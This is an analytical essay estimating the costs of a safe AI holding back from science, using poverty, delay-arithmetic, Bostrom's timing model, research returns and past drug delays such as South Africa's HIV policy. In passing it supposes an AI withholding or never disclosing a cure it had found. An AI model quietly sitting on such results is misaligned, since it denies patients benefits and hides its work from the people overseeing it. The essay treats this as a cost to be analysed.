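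An AI's restraint can do harm even where rich countries could have paid instead. A family that growth would have lifted out of poverty, and that will never receive a transfer, stays poor because the growth came late. Rich countries are also responsible because they didn't pay, but the family still waits just as long. The poverty that can't be attributed to restraint is the part that would have continued even if the AI had done everything it could, such as poverty caused by a war it had no means to stop.

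### What AI has done for poor countries so far

The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. In the full report, the World Bank makes a narrower claim about expertise. Training enough doctors, agronomists and teachers takes generations, and AI could make some of their knowledge available to people who will never meet one. A century of income growth in a decade would be extraordinary. Growth of 2 per cent a year multiplies income by about seven over a century, and doing that in ten years would take growth of 22 per cent a year.

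One of the clearer results comes from farming in the Indian state of Telangana, where an AI weather forecasting system let smallholders plan for the season ahead. Some spent up to a third more on their farms, and others saved as much as $560 each. The World Bank also reports that AI tutoring programmes have produced meaningful gains in learning in several countries. Researchers have published a great deal about AI in health, but only 0.2 per cent of the articles measure whether it improved patients' health or the quality or efficiency of care.

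AI tools from rich countries often work badly in poorer ones. One in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because its training data reflected medical practice in high-income countries. Another, which looks for diabetic eye damage, rejected more than a fifth of nurses' pictures because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training images. Many people can't use such tools at all. About a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no regular electricity, and by April 2025 only 0.7 per cent of internet users in low-income countries had taken up ChatGPT, compared with nearly 25 per cent in high-income countries.

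The World Bank concedes that definitive evidence of AI speeding up economic growth is hard to find. It also expects much smaller productivity gains in developing countries than in rich ones if AI use stays as it is. This is good evidence about today's tools, but weaker evidence about an AI that could do the work of the best agronomists and engineers. Such an AI might breed maize that survives drought or design a cheaper way to power a village, and a farmer could benefit from either without owning a phone.

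### The wage advantage

AI could also make poor countries poorer. Countries such as South Korea and China escaped poverty through long periods of rapid growth, much of it from selling goods that their workers could make more cheaply than workers in rich countries. Companies move shirt factories to Dhaka and call centres to Manila because wages there are low, but they would have little reason to do so if a machine could do the job for the same price anywhere. The World Bank notes that nearly all poor households have no productive asset except their capacity to work, so they have little to fall back on if it loses value.

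There is little sign yet of AI causing job losses in developing countries outside a few industries. The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, against 14.2 per cent in high-income countries. Generative AI could make a further 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing countries more productive, almost the same share as in high-income countries. Employment in developing countries has even grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. The losses so far are mainly in call centres and similar outsourced office work. In South Asia, the firms with the closest ties to foreign customers have changed most.

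These figures are only partly reassuring because they describe programs that work with words and images. Most poor people work with their hands, and capable robots could put their jobs at risk too. The figures also count existing jobs, so they leave out jobs that AI would prevent from being created, such as those at a factory that would otherwise have opened in Ethiopia in 2035.

Whether holding AI back hurts the poor depends on which work it is kept out of. If AI is kept out of plant breeding so that scientists can keep their roles, farmers get better seeds later and gain nothing in exchange. Keeping it out of garment making may preserve the route by which other countries grew rich, though shoppers would pay more for clothes. Poor families would also lose the benefit of cheaper clothes, but that is probably worth less to them than a wage.

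### What a five-year delay would add

Suppose an AI could raise growth in poor countries enough to lift 30 per cent of today's extremely poor people, about 243 million, over the poverty line. The World Bank estimates that the same number fewer would be poor today if progress had kept up its pace of 2000 to 2013. If the AI holds back for five years, and everything afterwards happens five years later than it would have, each of those people spends five more years in extreme poverty. The delay therefore adds about 1.2 billion person-years of extreme poverty (243 million × 5). The total is the same whether the AI would have lifted them all out in one year or over ten, as long as every escape comes five years later.

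The total depends mostly on the assumed share. At 10 per cent the delay adds about 400 million person-years, and at 50 per cent about 2 billion. Counting everyone would give 4 billion, but that assumes an AI could end poverty in countries at war as easily as anywhere else. Thirty per cent is a generous assumption for today's tools, which have not yet measurably sped up growth in any poor country, but it could easily be too low for an AI that outperformed the best human experts in farming, energy and medicine.

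The sum also assumes that nobody in the group would have escaped poverty during those five years without AI. This is roughly right while global progress is at a standstill, but the sum would overstate the harm if growth recovered. It would overstate the harm greatly if rich countries paid for transfers during the delay. Five years of transfers, at about $500 billion a year, would cost $2.5 trillion and prevent most of the added poverty.

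## How is the cost of a delay calculated?

The cost of a five-year delay in ending poverty was the number of people multiplied by the length of their wait. Deaths can be calculated the same way. If a cure would prevent P deaths a year once it is in full use, and it arrives T years late, the delay leads to P × T additional deaths. The calculations below use round numbers for illustration, except where a source is named.

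### Deaths per year times years of delay

Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. Suppose a cure could prevent half of those deaths, and an AI that could have found it holds back for one year. Then P is 5 million, T is 1, and the delay leads to 5 million preventable deaths, or nearly 14,000 a day. If the delay lasted 20 years, roughly the time AI might save on a disease with no good treatment today, it would lead to 100 million preventable deaths.

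A slow roll-out doesn't change the total number of deaths caused by a delay, even though factories need time to make a cure and hospitals need time to learn to use it. The table shows how many millions of deaths a cure prevents if it takes five years to come into full use.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure on time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
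| Cure one year late | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Extra deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The gradual roll-out spreads the 5 million extra deaths over five years. If the cure had reached everyone at once, they would all have come in the first year, but the total would have been the same.

Delaying a cure by T years causes P × T extra deaths, whatever the shape of its roll-out. On a graph of the deaths the cure prevents each year, the curve climbs from zero to P and stays there. A delay shifts the whole curve T years to the right, and the extra deaths are the area between the two curves. The gap is T years wide at every height from zero to P, so its area is P × T.

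The formula assumes that a delayed cure would spread as quickly as one that arrived on time. If hospitals used the year of delay to train staff and build clinics, the cure would spread faster once it arrived, and the cost of the delay would be less than P × T.

P can also change. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* reports United Nations projections that deaths worldwide will keep rising and will overtake births in 2084. A delay to a cure for a disease of old age would then do more harm in 2060 than the same delay today. Better treatment lowers P, so if human researchers and doctors keep cutting cancer death rates without AI's help, a cure will have fewer deaths left to prevent.

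### From deaths to life-years

A cure only postpones death. A man cured of bowel cancer at 68 may die of a stroke at 80, and a delay would take those 12 years from him. If the patients in the cancer example would have lived another 15 years on average with the cure, a one-year delay loses 75 million life-years (5 million × 15), or 60 million QALYs if their health in those years would have been 0.8 on the scale from 0 to 1. The 15 years are a guess, and at 10 years the loss falls to 50 million life-years.

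How long a survivor lives depends on which other diseases have cures. A woman saved from cancer gains more years if nobody dies of heart disease any more. Each cancer death therefore means more lost years of life in a world that has already cured many other diseases, and a count of deaths doesn't include this difference.

Discounting makes the loss smaller. At 3 per cent a year, the next 15 years of someone's life count as about 12, so the 75 million life-years shrink to about 60 million. If the cure was not due for another 20 years, the loss counts as about 33 million life-years today.

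With discounting, the shape of the roll-out matters, because a slow one spreads the extra deaths from a delay over later years. If a cure takes five years to reach everyone, the discounted loss is about 6 per cent smaller than if everyone had got it at once. If it takes fifty years, the loss is almost half as large. Anyone who discounts patients' later years must also discount what scientists gain from keeping their work, since most of those gains also lie in the future.

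### A one-off delay and a lasting slowdown

In the cancer example, the AI waits a year and then does everything it could have done before. This is a one-off delay, so every advance arrives a year late. In a lasting slowdown, progress is permanently slower, so each advance is delayed by more than the one before it.

Suppose there are three diseases, and curing each one would save a million lives a year. An AI would cure them in years 5, 10 and 15. People working without it would take four times as long.

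| | AI's cure | People's cure | Delay | Deaths from the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease A | Year 5 | Year 20 | 15 years | 15 million |
| Disease B | Year 10 | Year 40 | 30 years | 30 million |
| Disease C | Year 15 | Year 60 | 45 years | 45 million |

Leaving all three cures to people would cause 90 million additional deaths. If the AI instead waited one year and then cured the diseases in years 6, 11 and 16, the delay would cause 3 million.

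Each further disease widens the gap between the lasting slowdown and the one-off delay. One that AI would cure in year 20 and people in year 80 adds 60 million deaths to the slowdown and one million to the delay. With ten diseases at the same five-year intervals, the slowdown causes 825 million deaths and the delay 10 million. Discounting narrows the gap but doesn't close it. At 3 per cent a year, the slowdown's 90 million deaths from the original three diseases count as about 41 million, and the delay's 3 million count as about 2.2 million.

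A temporary slowdown causes a one-off delay. If people work alone on the three diseases for ten years and then let the AI take over, they will have done only what the AI would have done in two and a half years. Every cure then comes seven and a half years late, so 22.5 million more people die, a quarter of the number who would die if people never changed course. Much of the harm from a lasting slowdown therefore depends on whether people can reverse it.

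Togelius's argument that full automation would only bring the cure for cancer forward considers just one disease. A permanent rule limiting science to the pace people can manage without AI would cause longer delays for diseases that are harder to cure. Some forms of restraint would do much less harm. A country that spent a year debating what it wanted AI to do in medicine, and then let it work at full speed, would cause a one-off delay. Requiring AI to work no faster than its human colleagues could follow would slow progress permanently, but only mildly if they could follow nearly everything.

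### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom combines all causes of death and counts years of life. His model gives everyone the same yearly risk of dying, which is 1 in 40 before superintelligence and 1 in 1,400 after it. If the risk stays constant, a person's expected remaining life is one divided by that risk, or 40 and 1,400 years respectively.

The 40 is life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, rounded. The 1,400 comes from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, which is between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent a year. Bostrom considers the 1,400 conservative because superintelligence could also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill people at that age.

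He built the model to work out how long a safety delay is worth. Waiting lowers the chance that the AI kills everyone, while people go on dying of other things. If the AI's risk is zero, a person's expected remaining years when the AI arrives after T years are:

E(T) = 40 × (1 − e^(−T/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−T/40)

The first term is the time she can expect to live during the wait. The second is 1,400 years multiplied by the chance that she is still alive when it ends. With no wait, the total is 1,400 expected years. With a one-year wait, her chance of surviving until the AI arrives is about 97.5 per cent, and the total falls by about 34 years, to about 1,366. Bostrom does not give the 34-year figure, but it follows from his formula. A ten-year wait lowers the total by about 300 years.

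Nearly all of that loss comes from the assumption that AI would let people live for more than a thousand years. Bostrom also considers a case in which AI adds only 20 years, raising remaining life from 40 years to 60, perhaps because ageing is too hard to stop. A one-year delay then loses about half a year of life per person.

The death rate of 1 in 40 is too high for this calculation. In a world of just over eight billion people, it would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the roughly 62 million implied by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. According to Statistics Times, the 2025 rate was 7.67 deaths per thousand people, or about 0.77 per cent. At that rate, the formula shows a one-year delay lowering life expectancy by about 10 years instead of 34.

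The mismatch arises because the risk of dying rises steeply with age. The average person may well have 40 years left, but few people die in the first of those years and many die in the last ones, so assuming a constant risk puts too many deaths early. The actual rate is low partly because the world's population is young. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) explains that the figure is not adjusted for age, so a country with an older population can have a higher death rate than an equally healthy younger one. Today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, so Bostrom's figure is less misleading for a delay of several decades than for one of a single year.

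The table shows what a year's wait costs an average person under different assumptions, with the AI's risk at zero throughout.

| Assumptions | Loss per person |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's two death rates | About 34 years |
| The actual death rate before AI, and 1 in 1,400 after | About 10 years |
| Bostrom's first rate, with AI adding only 20 years | About half a year |
| Bostrom's two rates, discounted at 3 per cent | About 0.8 discounted years |
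| The same, with life twice as good after AI | About 2.5 discounted years at today's quality |

Discounting greatly reduces the cost of a delay because, at 3 per cent, even an endless life counts as only about 33 years. Including improvements in the quality of life greatly increases the cost because everyone loses a year of better life by waiting, including the great majority who survive the wait.

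The model also implies that waiting does less harm once death rates fall. Bostrom considers a case where people become confident that, even without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. A 50-year wait would then carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than 10 years at today's rates. He thinks such a sudden drop is unlikely because trials and roll-out take a long time. But if an AI first helped to cure the biggest causes of death, a delay after that would lead to far fewer deaths than a delay now.

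By comparison, the 75 million life-years from the cancer example come to about three days for each person alive. Both estimates assume a one-year delay. They differ because Bostrom counts every death during the delay and assumes that each person who dies loses more than a thousand years of life.

### What the model leaves out

Bostrom counts only people alive now, an approach philosophers call person-affecting, and in most of his paper he measures how long and how well they live. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects to both choices in *Full speed ahead!* He finds the focus on living people startling because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make others care about the distant future. He also thinks that most people want things that length and quality of life don't capture, and that hardly anyone would accept a large risk of extinction for the chance to live to 1,000.

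Haggstrom also objects that the paper does not mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He anticipates that Bostrom could say the paper only works out what one moral view implies, but he thinks Bostrom should still take responsibility for which view he chose to publish first.

A reader of an online version of the paper made a similar complaint, writing that people care about their children having happy lives, and about the world not ending or being able to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately. He agreed that caring about one's children favours a later date, but said that caring about one's parents favours an earlier one. Bostrom compares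 superintelligence to surgery, and one objection was that his model gives the patient no say in it. He replied that the patient presumably decides, and that someone can still work out the trade-offs to help her.

Most of this criticism is about risking extinction, which does not apply to a safe AI. With a safe AI, counting future people makes a lasting slowdown look worse, because they would get their cures later too.

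The reader's point about wanting to live in a world one understands applies even if the AI is safe. Bostrom answered that AI could help people understand more, by explaining things better and perhaps by enhancing their minds, and that most people already can't explain the devices they use. That is a good answer for someone who wants to understand how a cure works, but a weaker one for someone who wants people to have found it. If the AI poses no risk, the formula always favours launching immediately, because it counts no other benefit of waiting. It can therefore estimate the cost of restraint without showing that the cost is too high.

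The formula also applies the longer life to everyone, although many patients never get existing drugs. If only half of people ever received treatments for ageing, the average person would lose half as much from a year's delay.

### The cost of slower science

Slower science would also leave people poorer than they could have been. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022), the economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimate the value of research by imagining that a country stops all innovation for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. The whole economy then reaches every level of productivity one year later than it would have.

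Three numbers determine the result. Income per person in the United States grows by about 1.8 per cent a year (g), the country spends about 2.7 per cent of its GDP on research and development (x/y), and Jones and Summers use a discount rate of 5 per cent (r). Skipping a year of innovation makes people 1.8 per cent poorer in every later year than they would have been, and the present value of that loss is g/r. The saving is the year's research budget. The ratio of what research brings to what it costs is therefore:

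(g/r) ÷ (x/y) = (0.018/0.05) ÷ 0.027 = 13.3

On average, a dollar spent on research returns about $13 to society. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, explains the logic with the example of a country that learns in one year to rotate its crops. The country pays for the discovery once and has larger harvests every year afterward.

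The result depends heavily on the discount rate. Jones and Summers note that governments use rates from 3.5 per cent in the United Kingdom to 7 per cent in the United States. The return per dollar is $19 at 3.5 per cent, $9.50 at 7 per cent and almost $67 at 1 per cent.

The ratio measures the return on research spending, whereas the cost of restraint depends on how much income is lost. In the simple version, for every $100 of yearly output, a missed year of innovation costs $36 and saves $2.70 in research spending. Jones and Summers's appendix accounts for continued growth in the economy and the research budget, which raises the loss to about $56 and the saving to about $4.20 but leaves the ratio unchanged.

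Jones and Summers then consider why their estimate might be too high. Research takes time to pay off, and an average lag of 6.5 years lowers the return from $13.30 to $9.60. New ideas often need new machines, and including their cost lowers the return to between $4 and $5.30. Some progress may also come from workers getting better at their jobs, without any spending on research. Other corrections raise the estimate, because official statistics miss many product improvements and because richer countries' discoveries also help poorer ones, usually after a longer delay. Jones and Summers conclude that a cautious figure is about $5 for each dollar, and that reasonable corrections could easily bring it to $10 or $20.

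Jones and Summers's calculation assumes that growth would stop without investment in innovation, which is a strong assumption. It also averages the return over all research, successful or not, while keeping progress at human pace would remove only the research that an AI would have added. Jones and Summers argue that extra research probably has about the same return as existing research, partly because nobody is good at predicting which projects will succeed. They cite a venture capital firm whose partners' first impressions of new companies barely predicted how those companies would do. If an AI could predict success, each extra project would be worth more than the average.

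If AI held back and innovation continued at human pace, the loss would be the growth that AI would have added. If AI would have doubled the growth of income per person from 1.8 to 3.6 per cent a year, each year of restraint would cost about as much as the missed year that Jones and Summers imagine. Incomes would be 16 per cent lower after ten years of restraint than they would have been without it, and 41 per cent lower after thirty. After those thirty years, people would be about 70 per cent richer than at the start, instead of nearly three times as rich. That loss is easier to bear in a country that is already comfortable than in one that relies on other countries' discoveries to escape poverty.

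The loss of income is in addition to the deaths, because GDP per person barely accounts for people living longer. Jones and Summers also offer a version that includes the value of longer lives, which raises the return to between about $16 and $32 per dollar, though they call these figures especially speculative. Adding the deaths from delayed cures to that version would count them twice.

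## What have past delays in medicine cost?

Any estimate of the welfare lost through restraint has to assume how many deaths a cure would prevent and how long it would be delayed. For a few past delays, researchers could take much of this information from records. They multiplied yearly losses by the length of the delay, or used a more detailed version of that calculation.

### South Africa's late start with HIV drugs

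In 1999, President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa announced that the HIV drug AZT was toxic and that his government would not provide it. AZT slows HIV and makes mothers less likely to pass it to their babies. Mbeki then questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, which cast doubt on every drug against the virus. His government restricted the use of donated supplies of nevirapine, another HIV drug, and obstructed a $72 million grant from the Global Fund, which pays for AIDS treatment in poorer countries.

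Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, compared the share of AIDS patients who received antiretrovirals with the share the country could have treated. They assumed treatment could have reached 5 per cent of those who needed it in 2000 and 50 per cent by 2005, as drugs became cheaper and foreign money arrived. For each year, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the gap between the two shares.

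| Year | AIDS deaths | Share treated | Share the country could have treated | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |

South Africa's delay in providing antiretroviral drugs led to an estimated 334,300 deaths from 2000 to 2005 (Chigwedere et al., 2008). Treatment would have given each patient about 6.7 more years, so about 2.2 million life-years were lost. An estimated 35,000 babies also caught HIV because the government was slow to provide nevirapine, which reduces transmission from mother to child. Those infections led to the loss of another 1.6 million life-years.

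The result depends mainly on how many patients South Africa could have treated. If coverage could have peaked at 40 per cent, the delay caused 226,800 deaths. If it could have reached 70 per cent, about what neighbouring Namibia achieved, the delay caused 503,300. Botswana, another neighbour, reached 85 per cent, so an assumption of 50 per cent looks cautious.

The death counts may be too high. Johnson, May and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, fitted their model to South Africa's register of deaths, which earlier models had not used. They found that adult HIV deaths peaked at 231,000 in 2006, below the 320,000 deaths (including children's) that Chigwedere and colleagues used for 2004 and 2005. Reducing the estimate of lives lost in the same proportion gives about 240,000.

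Johnson and colleagues also found that until 2005 most adults who died of HIV had never been diagnosed, so doctors could not have treated them without far more testing. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* reports that many hundreds of thousands of people still went without the drugs or died waiting after the government adopted a treatment plan. Some of the 334,300 would probably have died even under a government willing to provide treatment. But people have little reason to take a test when no treatment follows, so the government's refusal may explain some of the missing diagnoses. The loss was very probably in the hundreds of thousands of lives.

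### Covid-19 vaccines

The first Covid-19 vaccination outside a trial took place on 8 December 2020. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many lives vaccines saved over the following year. They fitted a model of the virus's spread to deaths in 185 countries, then ran it again without vaccines and compared the results.

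Using officially reported deaths, the model estimates that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths (range 13.7 to 15.9 million). Many countries missed most of their Covid deaths. To account for this, a second estimate uses excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, and puts the total at 19.8 million (range 19.1 to 20.4 million). The ranges don't overlap because they reflect uncertainty within the model but not the choice of data.

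The estimate's main weakness is its assumption that people would have behaved the same way without vaccines. With 31 million people dying in a year, governments would have closed more schools and workplaces, and frightened people would have stayed at home. Watson and colleagues say they did not try to account for this. Vaccines therefore probably saved fewer than 19.8 million lives, though they also spared people longer lockdowns.

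The same model can estimate how many more deaths the vaccines would have prevented if they had arrived sooner. Poorer countries waited longer because supplies were short, some countries obtained a larger share and manufacturers failed to meet their contracts. Vaccines prevented about 180,000 deaths in low-income countries. They would have prevented about 80,000 more (45 per cent) if each of those countries had vaccinated 20 per cent of its people by the end of 2021, the target of the vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX. At WHO's target of 40 per cent, they would have prevented about 200,000 more (111 per cent).

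The model's figures also imply that about 6.4 million people died before the first vaccination. If a vaccine had been ready within 100 days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, and had prevented 63 per cent of those deaths, the same share as in the real first year of vaccination, it would have saved roughly 4 million lives. It would also have saved more lives in 2021, because more people would already have been vaccinated. But trials to show whether the vaccines worked and were safe took up much of the time before December 2020.

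### Golden Rice

A lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Golden Rice has two added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its developers had a prototype in 1999 and expected varieties for farmers by 2002. But environmental groups such as Greenpeace opposed the crop, governments demanded extensive tests of genetically modified plants, and by 2014 no country had approved it.

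Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated how much India had lost by waiting ten years for Golden Rice. They used the pessimistic version of an earlier forecast, in which the rice would save about 204,000 healthy life-years a year. Over ten years, the loss is about 2 million healthy life-years, or 1.4 million after discounting at 3 per cent. They give no range for this figure, but the monetary benefits are nearly seven times as large under the optimistic forecast.

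They also calculated how much harm the government must have feared for the delay to make sense. In their model, a government can approve the rice now or wait to learn whether its fears are justified. Waiting is worthwhile only if the government thinks approval might do at least $1.7 billion of harm, or about $199 million a year over the decade. The same reasoning could apply to AI, since a government that kept it out of medicine for ten years to protect jobs would in effect be valuing those jobs at some minimum amount.

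Critics disputed whether Golden Rice would have worked. Greenpeace argued in 2005 that a two-year-old would need to eat about three kilograms of rice a day to get enough vitamin A. Wesseler and Zilberman reply that this assumes the child gets vitamin A from nothing else. They cite a study in which 60 grams of the rice, about half a cup, provided 60 per cent of the recommended daily intake for Chinese children aged six to eight. But versions of the rice differ more than twentyfold in beta-carotene, and breeders increased the amount after the prototype, so rice planted in 2002 might have helped much less than the rice in that study.

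Other critics said that the crop was not ready in 2002, and that vitamin supplements and better diets could do the same job. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) reply in *Golden Rice* that experienced breeders had expected it to be ready by 2002 and that regulation slowed the work. Because regulators approve one genetically altered plant at a time, breeders had to cross a single plant into local varieties instead of testing many candidates at once. As for supplements, Wesseler and Zilberman point out that vitamin A deficiency was still common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

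Their answer about supplements is convincing, but their answer about the date is less so. Faster breeding would have required different rules from the start, and nobody knows how quickly it would have gone under those rules. If the rice had not been ready until 2008, India would have lost four years of benefits, or about 800,000 healthy life-years before discounting, instead of ten years.

### Thalidomide and the American drug lag

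In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in other countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought there was too little evidence that it was safe and kept asking for more. While the company was waiting, doctors elsewhere discovered that the drug caused severe deformities in babies. More than 10,000 babies were affected, mainly in Europe and Australia, according to the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank. The United States had almost no cases because Kelsey had delayed the drug.

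Congress responded in 1962 with a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The Cato Institute argues that this law would have done little or nothing to prevent the thalidomide disaster. This is fair, because Kelsey had held the drug back under the existing safety rules. The disaster strongly supports checking drugs for safety, but it is weak evidence for everything the FDA later required.

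New drugs then began to reach Americans later than Europeans, which critics called the drug lag. The pharmacologists William Wardell and Louis Lasagna compared the United States with Britain. Time's *The Drug Lag* reported that of 180 new drugs introduced in the two countries in the decade from 1962, just 21 were at first available only in the United States. Congress's auditors blamed the practices of drug companies as well as the FDA, according to a 1979 article in *Regulation*, a magazine that the Cato Institute now publishes.

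The best-known example is beta blockers, which reduce the risk of death after a heart attack. Econlib, a free-market economics website, says that they were available in Europe in 1967 but not in the United States until 1976, mainly because the FDA feared that long-term use might cause tumours. Estimates of the deaths vary about fourfold:

- Pandolfi, in *The Invisible Graveyard*, gives about 30,000 for a delay of three years.
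- Econlib's figure of at least 10,000 lives a year comes to 90,000 over nine years.
- Lasagna estimated 119,000 for a delay of eight years, according to Utopia, You Are Standing in It's *How many people has the FDA killed today?* (2014).

Most of the difference comes from how long each source thinks the delay lasted. Pandolfi's figure and Econlib's both work out to 10,000 deaths a year, and Lasagna's to about 15,000. Wardell estimated in 1978 that one beta blocker, practolol, could save 10,000 Americans a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. An earlier launch in the United States would have harmed some patients as well as saving others. Lasagna's 119,000 are people the drugs might have helped, not necessarily people they would have saved.

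The sources on the drug lag are mostly opponents of regulation, and their figures are much rougher than those for South Africa. Beta blockers save lives after heart attacks, so a delay of several years probably led to tens of thousands of deaths. It is harder to show that the 1962 law as a whole did more harm than good. Truth on the Market's *A Brief History of the US Drug Approval Process* (2023) calls it possible, perhaps even probable, that the delays caused more deaths than the FDA's extra caution prevented. That comparison depends on how many people would have been harmed by the dangerous or useless drugs the law kept off the market, which nobody can count.

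### Why people notice one kind of death more than the other

The victims of a delayed drug are harder to identify than the victims of a harmful one. When a baby is born without arms because its mother took thalidomide, a doctor can eventually connect the two, newspapers can print the child's photograph, and the family can sue the company. If a man dies of a second heart attack in 1971 because beta blockers are not on sale, his death looks like any other heart attack. His widow doesn't know that a drug might have saved him, and his doctor may not know either. Researchers can later estimate how many people died this way, but they can't tell who those people were.

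Officials have more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one. Pandolfi reports that Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said he couldn't find a case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a new drug. The lawyer Sam Kazman makes a similar point about interleukin-2, a kidney cancer treatment that was on sale in nine European countries before the FDA approved it. He estimates that if the drug would have helped 10 per cent of the patients, the delay contributed to 3,000 early deaths, and he asks whether anyone has seen photographs of those people.

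The Patriot Post (2011), which reports Kazman's argument, adds that the FDA was worried because the drug killed 5 per cent of patients in trials, whereas the disease kills every patient once it has spread. The better comparison is between the 5 per cent killed and the 10 per cent whom Kazman assumes the drug would help, and by that measure the FDA had much more reason to hesitate.

Victims of delay can become visible if they know a remedy exists. South Africans with HIV knew people elsewhere were taking drugs that kept them alive, and campaigners took the government to the Constitutional Court over nevirapine and won in 2002. Patients could not campaign for a cure that an AI had found but not disclosed. They would be like the man who died in 1971, except that no other country would be selling the drug.

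### What carries over to AI

The South African case is the best guide to the harm an AI would do by withholding a cure it already had. The drugs existed, doctors knew how well they worked, and neighbouring countries showed how quickly a government could provide them. Even so, the highest estimate of the harm is more than twice the lowest. If an AI never looked for a cure, researchers would have no drug to test and no country like Botswana for comparison. They could make a better estimate if one country held its AI back and another didn't, because cures would then appear in one country before the other, as new drugs did in Britain before the United States.

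These delays were meant to prevent harm, not to preserve anyone's role. Mbeki said that AZT was poisonous, the FDA feared that beta blockers might cause tumours, and Golden Rice's opponents warned of harm to health and farming. In principle, evidence could answer each of these objections. The FDA ordered long-term animal studies of beta blockers, and once the results were good enough it had no reason to keep waiting. If an AI holds back so that scientists keep their work, better evidence that its cures are safe does not remove the reason for delay. Past delays ended when officials changed their minds or lost the argument about the facts, but a delay of this kind could continue for as long as people wanted the work.

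Thalidomide is also a poor argument for this kind of restraint. Kelsey's delay was useful because doctors learned something about the drug in the meantime. An AI's cure would go through the same trials as any other, so nobody would learn anything more about its safety by making patients wait another ten years for a human team to find the same molecule.

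## What does holding back protect, and how much is it worth?

People who want even a safe AI to hold back usually say they are protecting agency, a word that covers at least four goods: achievement, meaning in one's work, self-government, and the skills to act later. An AI that cured cancer would take some of these goods from some people and leave the other goods intact.

### What an AI that cured cancer would take away

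In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently brings about a result. Climbing a mountain is an achievement, but taking a helicopter to the top isn't. She thinks much of the value comes from the difficulty and the competence, so an achievement can be great even if the result is worth little. The philosopher Thomas Hurka makes a similar point about games. Getting a ball into a hole is pointless in itself, but doing it skilfully under rules that make it hard can still be good.

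If an AI found the cure, the scientists who would otherwise have found it would lose one of the greatest achievements open to anyone. Violinists and carpenters would not lose anything like this, and patients would have more years for achievements of their own. People can also keep doing difficult things that machines do better. They still play chess, for example, though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. If difficulty and competence were all that mattered, cancer researchers could keep looking for a cure the AI already had. Most of them would probably find this pointless, which suggests they also care about being needed.

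More people find meaning in their work than achieve something great. A laboratory technician, for example, can find it without ever discovering anything. Friehe and Pfeifer (2025) cite the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who argued that a job gives people a structure for their time and a part in a collective purpose as well as an income. A cure for cancer would end much of the work of cancer researchers and of the nurses and surgeons who treat the disease, but most of that work would end whether people or AI found the cure. Holding AI back protects the researchers' extra years of searching and their chance of being on the team that succeeds.

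Self-government means that a person makes the choices that shape her life, or that a people decide together what happens to their society. A patient can refuse a drug no matter who discovered it, so an AI's cure only adds to her options. A people would lose some self-government if an AI or its owner decided which diseases to work on without asking anyone. They could keep it by choosing the diseases themselves and leaving the research to the AI, just as a town still governs itself when it votes for a bridge and hires engineers from elsewhere to design it.

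The skills people need to act later are the easiest of these goods to overlook. *Automating science* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the Centre de biophysique moléculaire in France, points out that books and databases hold only part of what scientists know. Chemists learn the rest by handling chemicals and working beside experienced chemists. If all the chemists died, their books would become unintelligible, like ancient texts in scripts nobody can read. The writer concludes that if a machine did all future science, no human scientists would be left after a few decades, and nobody could judge whether to trust the machine.

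If people know that the AI is reliable, they don't need experts to vouch for it. Human skills would still be useful if a war or a bankruptcy made the AI unavailable. One cure from AI would hardly affect those skills, since universities would go on training chemists and doctors for every other disease. The skills would disappear only if AI did nearly all research for a generation, and the people left without them would mostly be those born later.

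The same is true of the other large losses. If AI did all research in every field, no child could grow up to discover anything that people needed her to discover. Togelius expressed this fear at NeurIPS, and it is a much greater loss than cancer researchers having to change fields. But keeping AI out of all research would delay far more than one cure.

### What people pay to decide for themselves

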